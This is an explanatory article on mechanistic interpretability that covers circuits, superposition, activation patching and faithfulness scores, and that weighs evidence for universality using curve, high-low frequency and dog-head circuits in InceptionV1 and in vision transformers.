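# Interpretable circuits that recur across vision and language models

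## Circuits, and what it means for two networks to share one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network recognises a dog or finishes a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by studying the weights and the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers can understand in this way.

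Researchers have found circuits in image classifiers and in language models, and some of these look alike across models. It is hard to determine how alike they are, because two networks can be "the same" in several senses and match in one but not another.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. When a neuron is active, it pushes a neuron in the next layer up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

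Image networks usually use convolutional layers, which slide one small grid of weights across the whole image so that the same detector runs at every location. The weights connecting two detectors in neighbouring layers therefore form a small grid that can be viewed as an image. In a 5×5 convolution, this grid has 25 weights, each giving the effect on the later detector when the earlier one fires at a particular offset. Viewing the weights this way makes them much easier to read, and it is how researchers saw that a curve detector was built from smaller curve detectors.

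Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers at each position, the residual stream. Two sorts of component read from this vector and add to it. An attention head scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one and brings over a mixture of information from them in proportion to the scores. An MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. If one leaves aside a normalisation step, the stream after layer ℓ is just a sum:

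h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the attention heads have added so far) + (everything the MLPs have added so far)

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, treat this sum as central to the study of transformers, since it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate components. It also loosens the idea of a connection. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 by leaving something in the stream, with no help from the layers between. At the end the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

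### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a name has already appeared. Some features have their own neuron, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It does not seem to track anything that cats and cars have in common. Neurons like this make weights hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections.

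So a feature may instead be a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The leading explanation for mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Using these causes some interference between features, which stays tolerable as long as few are present at once. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because mixed neurons can also form when there are enough neurons for every feature.

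Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild h from z. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths in z. When it works, each entry of z responds to one recognisable thing. A transcoder uses the same method to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features describe what the MLP does to that input.

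Both tools add their own noise. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds (random starting points) often share fewer than half their features. So when a feature is found in one model but not in another, the second model may still have it, and its autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

### How to test a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made of features or components and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The last condition is the main restriction, since any path from input to output is a subgraph. Researchers show that a proposed circuit meets it by intervening on the network and observing the effects.

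Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a hypothetical example in which a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and only two components matter for this task. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the two together and raises the logit for "Prize".

Someone who did not know this could begin with ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but setting it to its average over many inputs is slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for the network. Ablating the head stops "Nobel" from reaching the neuron, so the logit for "Prize" falls, while ablating an unrelated head does not change it. The weakness of ablation is that it removes everything the component was doing, including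 work that has nothing to do with the prize.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, say two random English words, saves the activations, and pastes one of them into the run on "Nobel Peace". Only a component that handles the difference between the two prompts can show an effect, so the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a researcher would patch from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model stores the landmark, or from the same phrase in Italian to find where it stores the language.

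The direction of the patch matters too. Pasting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary. In the toy model, the word embeddings, the head and the neuron all are. Pasting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, and only the neuron is. The head's clean output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both. The pattern reverses when two heads can each do the whole job. Each is sufficient, but corrupting either one changes nothing because the other still does the job. Real language models contain backup heads of this kind, which make the main heads look less important than they are.

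These experiments judge components one or a few at a time. Faithfulness is a score for the whole circuit: how much of the model's behaviour on a task survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is average performance on the task, M the full model, C the circuit on its own, and ∅ the model with all its heads ablated. Suppose that "Prize" leads its nearest rival by 10 logits in the full model, by 0 when everything is corrupted, and by 9 when only the toy circuit stays intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. If the proposed circuit had left out the head, the score would be near zero.

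A faithful circuit can be a small part of a real model. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in language models, looked for circuits that recovered at least 80% of performance in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In these models, a circuit of 10,000 connections contains less than 1% of all connections, and one of 100,000 contains less than 7%.

Faithfulness compares outputs, however, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that matching the model's output on a given input is very limited evidence that a circuit uses the same algorithm. A circuit can also score well but be incomplete. For example, it may lack components that lower the model's performance, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) mentions. Quite different circuits can also score well on the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness.

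### Three claims from 2020

The programme of studying circuits took its present form in March 2020, when Olah and colleagues, all of them at OpenAI, published three claims that they labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
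3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modeled this list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a bold claim was worth stating even at the risk of such an error. Their own third claim, universality, had the least evidence, which they described as anecdotal.

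The first two claims could be true of a single network. Without the third, universality, researchers could learn nothing about one model from a circuit found in another, and they would have to study every model from scratch. Work on one image classifier has already taken thousands of hours. Olah and colleagues compared this situation to biology if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, where a general science of cells would hardly make sense. If universality held in full, they imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could look up for any model. If it mostly failed, the field would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that they stopped changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons would carry over and others would not.

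Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if universality holds, what people learn from small models, which are far easier to analyze, will transfer to the large models in use. If it does not, they argue, effort should move to automated methods that can work on large models directly.

One might call a circuit that recurs in this way "model-agnostic", meaning that it does not belong to any one model. This use is easy to confuse with that of Bereska and Gavves (2024), who in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* apply the word to interpretability methods that treat a model as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs. The two uses are nearly opposite, because a circuit that recurs across models is a finding about the models' internals.

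To prove that networks share a circuit, Olah and colleagues argue, researchers should first characterise the features, then find their counterparts across several layers of several models, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. Correlated activations are not enough. In their example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same pictures, even though the two features differ in important ways.

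### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can agree in their behaviour, in the algorithm that produces the behaviour, in the components that carry out the steps of the algorithm, or in the weights themselves. A very small function shows how far apart these are. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output):

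Network A: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Network B: ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

| x, y | A: hidden neurons | A: output | B: hidden neurons | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The outputs match in every row, so A and B behave the same way, but their algorithms differ. Network A compares the inputs. One neuron fires when x is on and y is off, the other fires when y is on and x is off, and the output is their sum. Network B counts the inputs that are on. Its first neuron holds that count, its second fires only when the count is above one, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second.

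The hidden neurons also lose different information. A's have the same values when neither input is on as when both are, while B's have the same values when only x is on as when only y is. So no formula, however complicated, could convert A's hidden values into B's, or B's into A's.

The outputs in the table can't reveal this, but a single ablation does. Setting B's second neuron to zero makes B output 2 when both inputs are on. Zeroing either neuron in A doesn't change its output in that case, because both are already at zero. Inputs from outside the task can also distinguish the networks. For example, at x = y = ½, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Saying that two networks have the same behaviour therefore always means that they behave the same on some chosen set of inputs.

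Comparing weights is the other extreme. Swapping the two hidden neurons of A changes the sign of all four weights in its first layer. The old and new networks then have no first-layer weight in common when compared entry by entry, yet they do the same computation. The same swap in B exchanges the constants and output weights of its two neurons, again without changing the algorithm. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 such orderings, and nothing leads two training runs from different seeds to the same one. Raw agreement in weights is therefore not a workable standard for separately trained networks. When people say that two models have the same weight structure, they mean that it is the same after the neurons have been matched up.

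Agreement in components is less strict than that but stricter than agreement in algorithm. If we replace the first neuron of A with two copies of itself, each counting for half in the output, the network still makes the same two comparisons and adds them. But two neurons now do the job of one, so the parts no longer match one to one. Similarly, one language model might perform a step with a single attention head while another splits the same step among several heads.

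Of the four terms, "algorithm" is the hardest to define, because it depends on how finely one describes the computation. A and B have the same algorithm under the coarsest description, "it computes XOR", but under the finest, where every multiplication counts, even A and its version with the doubled neuron differ. Descriptions between these extremes can allow many candidate algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count 56 distinct ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation in formulas at most three levels deep.

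Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept this dependence and build it into a definition. At a fixed level of description, two interpretations are equivalent if they fit the same networks. They tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures for the task by hand, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate.

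Their score for a pair of networks depends on how well a linear map can convert one network's internal activations into the other's. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves, while sorting networks averaged 0.01 against counting networks. So two networks can partly share an algorithm, and how much they share can to some extent be measured. The experiment tests only the score, because Sun and Toneva built the variants to share a procedure. It doesn't test whether training would lead separate networks to the same one.

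### Strong and weak universality

Once these levels are separated, the third claim from 2020 can be divided into a strong and a weak version. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are common principles to discover, but that any given model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks trained to multiply elements of mathematical groups gave evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. Bereska and Gavves use the same division, and list training settings, random seeds and architecture among the factors that could cause features and circuits to vary.

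For XOR, strong universality would mean that every network trained on the task came out as A, apart from the order of its neurons. Weak universality would mean that they all compared the inputs but divided the comparisons among their neurons in various ways. An even mixture of A and B would seem to count against both kinds of universality, unless someone stated the shared principle so loosely that it covered both networks. Weak universality is therefore a meaningful claim only if the principle is specific enough that a network could violate it.

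Researchers have not settled on these terms. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" to mean that models converge on shared algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even where their internal representations differ. They use "strong universality" to mean that the representations themselves converge towards a common form. The evidence for strong universality in this sense comes mostly from measures of how similar two models' activations are, and Barez and colleagues warn that recent studies found such results fragile.

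The same finding can therefore get different labels. Suppose the activations of two networks match closely after a linear map, but the circuits that produce them differ. Barez and colleagues could count this towards strong universality, but Chughtai and colleagues could not, because they also require the circuits to match. The 2023 definitions fit questions about circuits better because they cover the parts that do the computing as well as the values those parts produce.

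## Algorithms read from the weights of an image classifier

The most detailed attempts to read an algorithm from a network's weights concern InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It was trained to label photographs from ImageNet, not to detect curves, but ten neurons in its mixed3b layer respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. They are probably the best-understood neurons in the model.

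### From edges to curves

The curve circuit spans five layers. Most neurons in the first layer either are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle and one exact position, or detect contrast between two colours. A neuron in the second layer takes input from several Gabor filters with similar angles, so it still responds if the edge moves slightly or if its dark and light sides swap. The third layer combines these edges into lines and very small curves. The fourth layer, mixed3a, contains early curve detectors. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has ten full curve detectors, which take input from the early curve and line detectors and prefer curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

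The last step is the easiest to follow in the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) examines the 5×5 grid of weights between an early and a full curve detector with the same preferred orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc with the shape of the curve that the full detector responds to. The weights around the arc are close to zero or slightly negative. So the full detector is excited most strongly when the early detector fires at every point along the arc, which happens when the image has a short piece of curve at each point. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc and inhibit the full detector.

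Suppose, for illustration, that an early detector for the preferred orientation adds 1 at each of five points along the arc where it fires, and an early detector for the opposite orientation subtracts 1. A complete curve in the preferred orientation then gives 5, and a fragment that covers two of the points gives 2. A complete curve in the opposite orientation gives −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A busy texture that sets off both kinds of early detector at every point also gives 0. The negative weights may also explain why the full detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, although the early detectors in mixed3a still respond to them weakly.

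If the two orientations are close but not equal, the weights become lopsided, with larger values on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. And if both detectors turn by the same angle, the grid of weights turns with them. Write W(j→k, d) for the weight from an early detector with orientation j to a full detector with orientation k, at an offset d within the grid. Then for any rotation r between members of the family,

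W(j→k, d) ≈ W(j+r → k+r, d rotated by r)

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this property equivariance and find it in many parts of InceptionV1. Equivariance saves a great deal of work, because someone who understands one curve detector roughly understands the other nine. They demonstrate it with four curve detectors, which they chose for their clean weights and even 90-degree spacing. Other members of a family can have slightly different wiring.

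The grids simplify the network's computation. Between mixed3a and mixed3b, the signal passes through a narrow layer that mixes neurons at a single position, then a ReLU, then the 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and leave out the ReLU. They also leave out a long tail of small connections from other neurons. The account above therefore covers the main part of the computation, and some of the rest has not been interpreted.

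### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

Reading weights in this way depends on having the right names for the neurons at both ends. If the "early curve detectors" responded to something else, the arc of positive weights would mean something else too. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the mixed3b neurons detect curves. Four are behavioural, meaning that they concern which images make the neurons fire:

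1. Feature visualisation. Researchers start from noise and adjust the pixels of an image to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a curve.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excite a detector most contain curves at its preferred angle. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Synthetic examples. Drawn curves get the expected response across many curvatures and backgrounds, while straight lines and sharp corners get no strong response.
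4. Joint tuning. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one detector, that detector gradually goes quiet and its neighbour starts to fire. Between them the detectors cover the full circle.

The other three rest on the circuit:

5. Implementation. The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Use. The neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights combine the curves in the way those shapes require.
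7. Handwritten circuits. A person who sets the weights by hand, following the same procedure, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

The behavioural arguments compensate for one another's weaknesses. Drawn curves, which contain no clocks, can push one of the detectors, neuron 379, up to 24 standard deviations above its average. This rules out a clock detector, which photographs alone might suggest because many of those that most excite the neuron show clocks. Feature visualisation shows only what excites a neuron most, but neuron 379 is silent in 89% of cases and most of its responses are weak.

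To investigate those weak responses, Nick Cammarata, a member of the OpenAI team, sorted more than 800 images by hand without looking at the activations. Clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the neuron's average activation, which is lower than one might hope for in a curve detector. Some of the remainder was labelling error, because closer study found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The drawings also revealed a different weakness, as barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the response by several standard deviations.

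Behavioural tests cover only the images that somebody thought to try, and even perfect behavioural evidence would not determine which algorithm a network uses, as the two XOR networks in the previous section showed. The weights are more complete evidence, because anything that makes the neuron fire has to act through them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they could not say what many of the smaller weights do. They therefore concluded only that if anything besides curves makes these neurons fire, it does so rarely or weakly.

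### Building the circuit by hand

The seventh argument is the strongest, because a network built from a wrong account of the weights probably wouldn't work, even if the account sounded plausible.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this for the whole path from pixels to curves. According to Olah's slides on the project, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program did not copy the trained weights. The layers follow InceptionV1's sequence, from Gabor filters through lines and early curves to full curves. Each shape gets positive weights from the simpler shapes that run along it. The result has around 50,000 weights. A short program can produce that many useful weights only if they follow a few rules, and equivariance supplies many of those rules, since one template serves for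 a whole family of rotated neurons.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed drawn curves to both networks and compared the responses. The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations, but they do worse with variations in colour and texture, which the natural neurons tolerate well. They therefore capture the geometry of curve detection but miss some of what makes the natural neurons work on photographs. Part of what they miss can also be read from the weights. In the equivariance study, for example, colour-contrast detectors excite line detectors when the colour changes across the line and inhibit them when it changes along the line.

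A match on drawings does not establish a match inside the model, where later layers depend on the curve detectors' output. Neel Nanda's *An extremely opinionated annotated list of my favourite mechanistic interpretability papers* describes how the researchers substituted the artificial neurons into the circuit and compared its performance. Nanda calls the curve work a gold standard for interpretability. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah similarly describes writing weights by hand as a very high standard for understanding a system.

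The copy shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. It does not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, because a person might have invented a different one that gives similar responses. The case that InceptionV1 uses it rests on both the working copy and the trained weights, where the same rules are visible.

### A detector that nobody had predicted

Curves are a favourable case for this method because neuroscientists already knew of curve detectors in animals, and it is easy to guess how to build them from edges. Researchers may therefore have found what they expected to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that nobody on the project had expected. Each responds to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and smooth or blurry areas (low frequency) on the other.

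Such a pattern often marks the edge of an object in focus against a blurred background, as with the head feathers of a hummingbird. But the neurons also fire where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on a music player, so they do not detect only object boundaries. The researchers tested them more systematically by generating images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the divide and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

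Judging by the weights, an oriented detector like this probably combines two inputs with no orientation of their own, one on each side, rather than taking its orientation from earlier neurons that already have one. For every one of these detectors, the strongest inputs from the previous layer come from the same two groups of neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

To check the grouping, the researchers factorised the weights. Write W_k(n, p) for the weight from earlier neuron n, at position p, to detector k. They approximated it as

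W_k(n, p) ≈ h_n · H_k(p) + l_n · L_k(p)

The positive numbers h_n and l_n give neuron n's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and are the same for all the detectors. H_k and L_k map where each group excites or inhibits detector k. The two maps are nearly opposite (L_k ≈ −H_k), so a detector approximately sums the difference between the high-frequency and low-frequency signals over its field of view, counting it as positive on one side and negative on the other. Rotating the map gives the next detector in the family.

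The researchers tested separately whether the two groups relate to frequency, because the factorisation doesn't guarantee it. They showed the network images of patterns that each had a single frequency. The first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low ones, mostly regardless of the pattern's angle.

Neuron 181 in the earlier layer does not fit perfectly, because it already has a spatial structure but contributes as if it were another detector of fine texture. InceptionV1 also has a narrow layer at this point, similar to the one before mixed3b, and this narrow layer may make the split into two groups look unusually clean.

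The high-low frequency detectors mostly help neurons in mixed3b to detect boundaries. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from these detectors, eight detect boundaries of some kind. A change in frequency across a vertical line, in either direction, excites a detector for vertical boundaries, so it no longer matters which side is blurry. Negative weights let the absence of a frequency change count as evidence that an object continues.

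### Dog heads facing left and right

Both circuits so far lie in the early layers and deal with simple patterns, but the circuit for dog heads is deeper and spans four layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace two mirror-image pathways through three of these layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Both pathways then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

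The weights for detecting a head with a neck are positive for a head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. When the pathways merge, the areas of positive weight extend in different directions for the two views, so that the snouts end up at the same point. Olah and colleagues had not expected training to produce anything so orderly, since a network could recognise dogs from eyes, fur and snout without using the position of each part.

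In simplified form, the arrangement resembles Network A from the XOR example. If L and R are the evidence for each view, the two pathways compute something like ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L), and the last neuron adds the results. Strong evidence for both views at once would cancel out. The real circuit only partly does this, because information about some eyes and snouts also reaches the later head detectors by more direct routes.

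Olah reports that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the model misclassified animals facing right. This supports the claim that the model has separate pathways for the two views and relies on them. It is a weaker test than the one for curves, because removing a part shows that it matters but doesn't show that anyone has understood how it works.

### Cars stored in dog neurons

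Reading weights from neuron to neuron starts to fail deeper in the network. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, and its weights are easy to read. They are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. But Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

This case led Olah and colleagues to write about superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them in the same neurons, so a failure to separate them can't explain why those neurons respond to both. They suggest that the mixing does little harm because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place in a photograph.

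A "dog" neuron may also respond to cars, so a large weight from it may really concern cars. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The curve circuit is in the part of the network where the method works best, so the method's success there is little evidence of how well it would work in deeper layers.

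People looking for structure also selected these examples, and all of them come from one trained model. Similar circuits do appear in other models, however. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a progression from contrast to lines to curves in a network with a very different architecture.

### How many curve detectors there are

Sparse autoencoders later let researchers look for features that have no neuron of their own. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the first five layers, including mixed3b. The ten known curve detectors leave gaps at angles where no neuron responds strongly. Some of Gorton's features closely match the known neurons, and others fill several of the gaps. The 2020 work had therefore found real features but missed others because it looked at one neuron at a time.

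Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. The third feature could have been real or a failure of the autoencoder. When Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, which points to a failure. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples, with no systematic measure of how often autoencoders improve on neurons.

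Adding features to fill the gaps raises an awkward question, since there is no obvious number at which to stop. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the separate features are slices of a single continuous one. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its basic unit is a small block of directions where an ordinary autoencoder has a single direction. One block stayed active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution to the layer's activations traces a closed loop, which can be written as a sum of waves:

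m(θ) = Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)]

where θ is the curve's orientation, ω counts how many times a wave repeats per full turn, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. The waves with ω = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in all. The first tells apart all orientations. The second is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some families of detectors in InceptionV1 repeat after half a turn.

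On this view, a curve neuron measures how far the loop extends in one direction, and the ReLU keeps only the part of the loop near the neuron's preferred angle. Ten neurons give ten measurements, and an autoencoder with a larger dictionary gives more. Two networks could therefore represent curves in the same way but differ in the number and angles of their curve detectors. The rule for the weights is less sensitive to these differences because it depends on the angle between an early detector and a later one, not on how many of each there are.

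## The same visual circuits in other models and in animals

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed universality based on two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they found in four convolutional networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

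They called this evidence anecdotal and said it remained to be seen whether such features were the exception or the rule. It also fell well short of their own standard for a shared circuit, because it covered the neurons but not the pattern of weights connecting them across layers. For the weights, they argued only from plausibility. Researchers widely accept that image networks learn Gabor filters in their first layer, and if different networks also learn the same features in later layers, it would be natural for those features to connect in the same ways.

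### Comparing the weights

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closer to meeting the standard a year later. The researchers found individual neurons that act as these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They lay between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, about as deep as in InceptionV1. Their preferred angles varied a little between networks, but each family covered the full circle. A version of AlexNet trained on scenes also had some candidate detectors.

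*High-Low Frequency Detectors* then repeats its factorisation of the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In every network, one group responded to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, and the spatial maps of the two groups were nearly opposite, as in InceptionV1. The number of groups is not evidence of a shared circuit, because the factorisation always returns two. The paper also reports similar factors in models without a narrow layer, which removes the doubt about the one in InceptionV1.

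This is the best evidence so far that separately trained vision models share wiring as well as features. But it covers only a single step between neighbouring layers. The researchers identified the groups in the other networks by feature visualisation, which is a weaker check than the frequency measurements they made in InceptionV1. All the networks were convolutional, so they had to build every detector from a small grid of weights that slides across the image, and this constraint might explain some of the agreement.

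### Curve detectors in vision transformers

Vision transformers instead cut an image into square patches, treat each patch as a token, and use attention heads to move information between patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three such models. One had learned from labelled photographs, one (CLIP) from images with captions, and one (DINOv2) from images alone. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 non-experts found the autoencoder features easier to interpret than the models' neurons at every layer.

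The features included curve detectors. The researchers measured how those in the second layer of the label-trained model responded to curves at different angles. Each detector preferred a specific angle, and together they covered the whole range, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1. So curve detection does not depend on convolution. The architecture does affect other early features. For example, a detector for L-shaped corners fires when the corner is well aligned with the grid of patches, but does not fire when the same corner is split between patches.

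The evidence about wiring is thinner. The researchers traced the circuit for one feature, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and lines and simpler curves together feed the final feature. The sequence closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. To find it, they scored the connection from each earlier feature u to each later feature d as

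I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the activation of the feature they wanted to explain and u′ is the median value of u. The last factor is how far u stands above its usual level, and the other two estimate how much a change in u affects m by way of d. They then kept the strongest connections and worked backwards layer by layer.

This method leaves out where things are in the image. To keep the circuits small enough to read, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches and captured the attention heads and MLPs only indirectly, through the gradients. The most convincing detail in InceptionV1 was that the positive weights lay along an arc shaped like the curve. The vision transformer's circuit diagram indicates that lines contribute to curves, but not that the lines have to lie along the curve. A feature that added up suitable lines anywhere in the image would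 have the same diagram.

The researchers checked the method on whole-class predictions such as "Granny Smith". Faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes, was 94% in the label-trained model, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, while randomly chosen circuits scored 27% to 30%. These results give some confidence in the method, but they don't test the curve circuit itself.

### Dictionaries shared between models

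Searching other models for curve detectors can only show that curve detectors recur. It gives no idea how much of the rest of a network is shared. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, approached that question by training one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once. Suppose models A and B see the same photograph and produce activations h_A and h_B. The autoencoder turns h_A into a list z of feature strengths, and must then rebuild both models' activations from that one list:

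h_A ≈ D_A z and h_B ≈ D_B z

where D_A and D_B translate the shared features into directions in each model. On other training steps the list comes from h_B. The resulting features ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended this idea to many layers in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), because a shared feature in one layer is not yet a shared circuit. They trained a single cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of several later ones, on a pair of large vision models. The training objective rewarded sparse features and accurate model outputs. For a class such as "rabbit", they then pruned the features down to a circuit in each model and looked at which features the two circuits shared.

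For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features were typically enough to keep 89–98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. These percentages are relative to the accuracy of the full circuit, not the original model. If a full circuit classified 80% of the images correctly, for example, keeping 89% of its accuracy would mean classifying about 71% correctly.

Hundreds of other features in the shared dictionary stayed in only one model's circuit after pruning. Both models represent these features, but only one relies on them for the class in question. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how the models weight the same concepts.

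They also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model. This is a more demanding test than accuracy, because it uses what they learned about one model to change another. They conclude that large vision models share algorithms that run over many layers.

The overlap is between features, so that conclusion goes a little further than the overlap alone supports. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Through Circuits* that most work on vision circuits identifies which neurons or features matter, and so describes what information a model encodes but not how the information travels. Their method instead selects connections between attention heads and MLPs. It compares the model's run on a photograph with its run on a copy in which an image generator has painted over the object, and drops each connection that makes little difference to the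 result. They used it to recover circuits from two vision transformers. Comparing such circuits between models would test more directly whether the models share wiring.

Training a shared dictionary also favours features that both models have, which can make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose that using a feature adds 1.5 units of sparsity penalty and removes 1 unit of error from each model that has it. A feature found in both models removes 2 units of error, so using it lowers the total loss. A feature found in only one removes 1 unit, so training will tend to drop it.

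It can also pair up features that merely tend to occur together, such as the fur and dog-body detectors in Olah and colleagues' example. A single entry that represents fur in model A and dog bodies in model B will reconstruct both sets of activations fairly well. High accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because either detector helps to recognise a dog. Testing the models on a photograph of a fur coat might reveal it, because the photograph shows fur without a dog's body.

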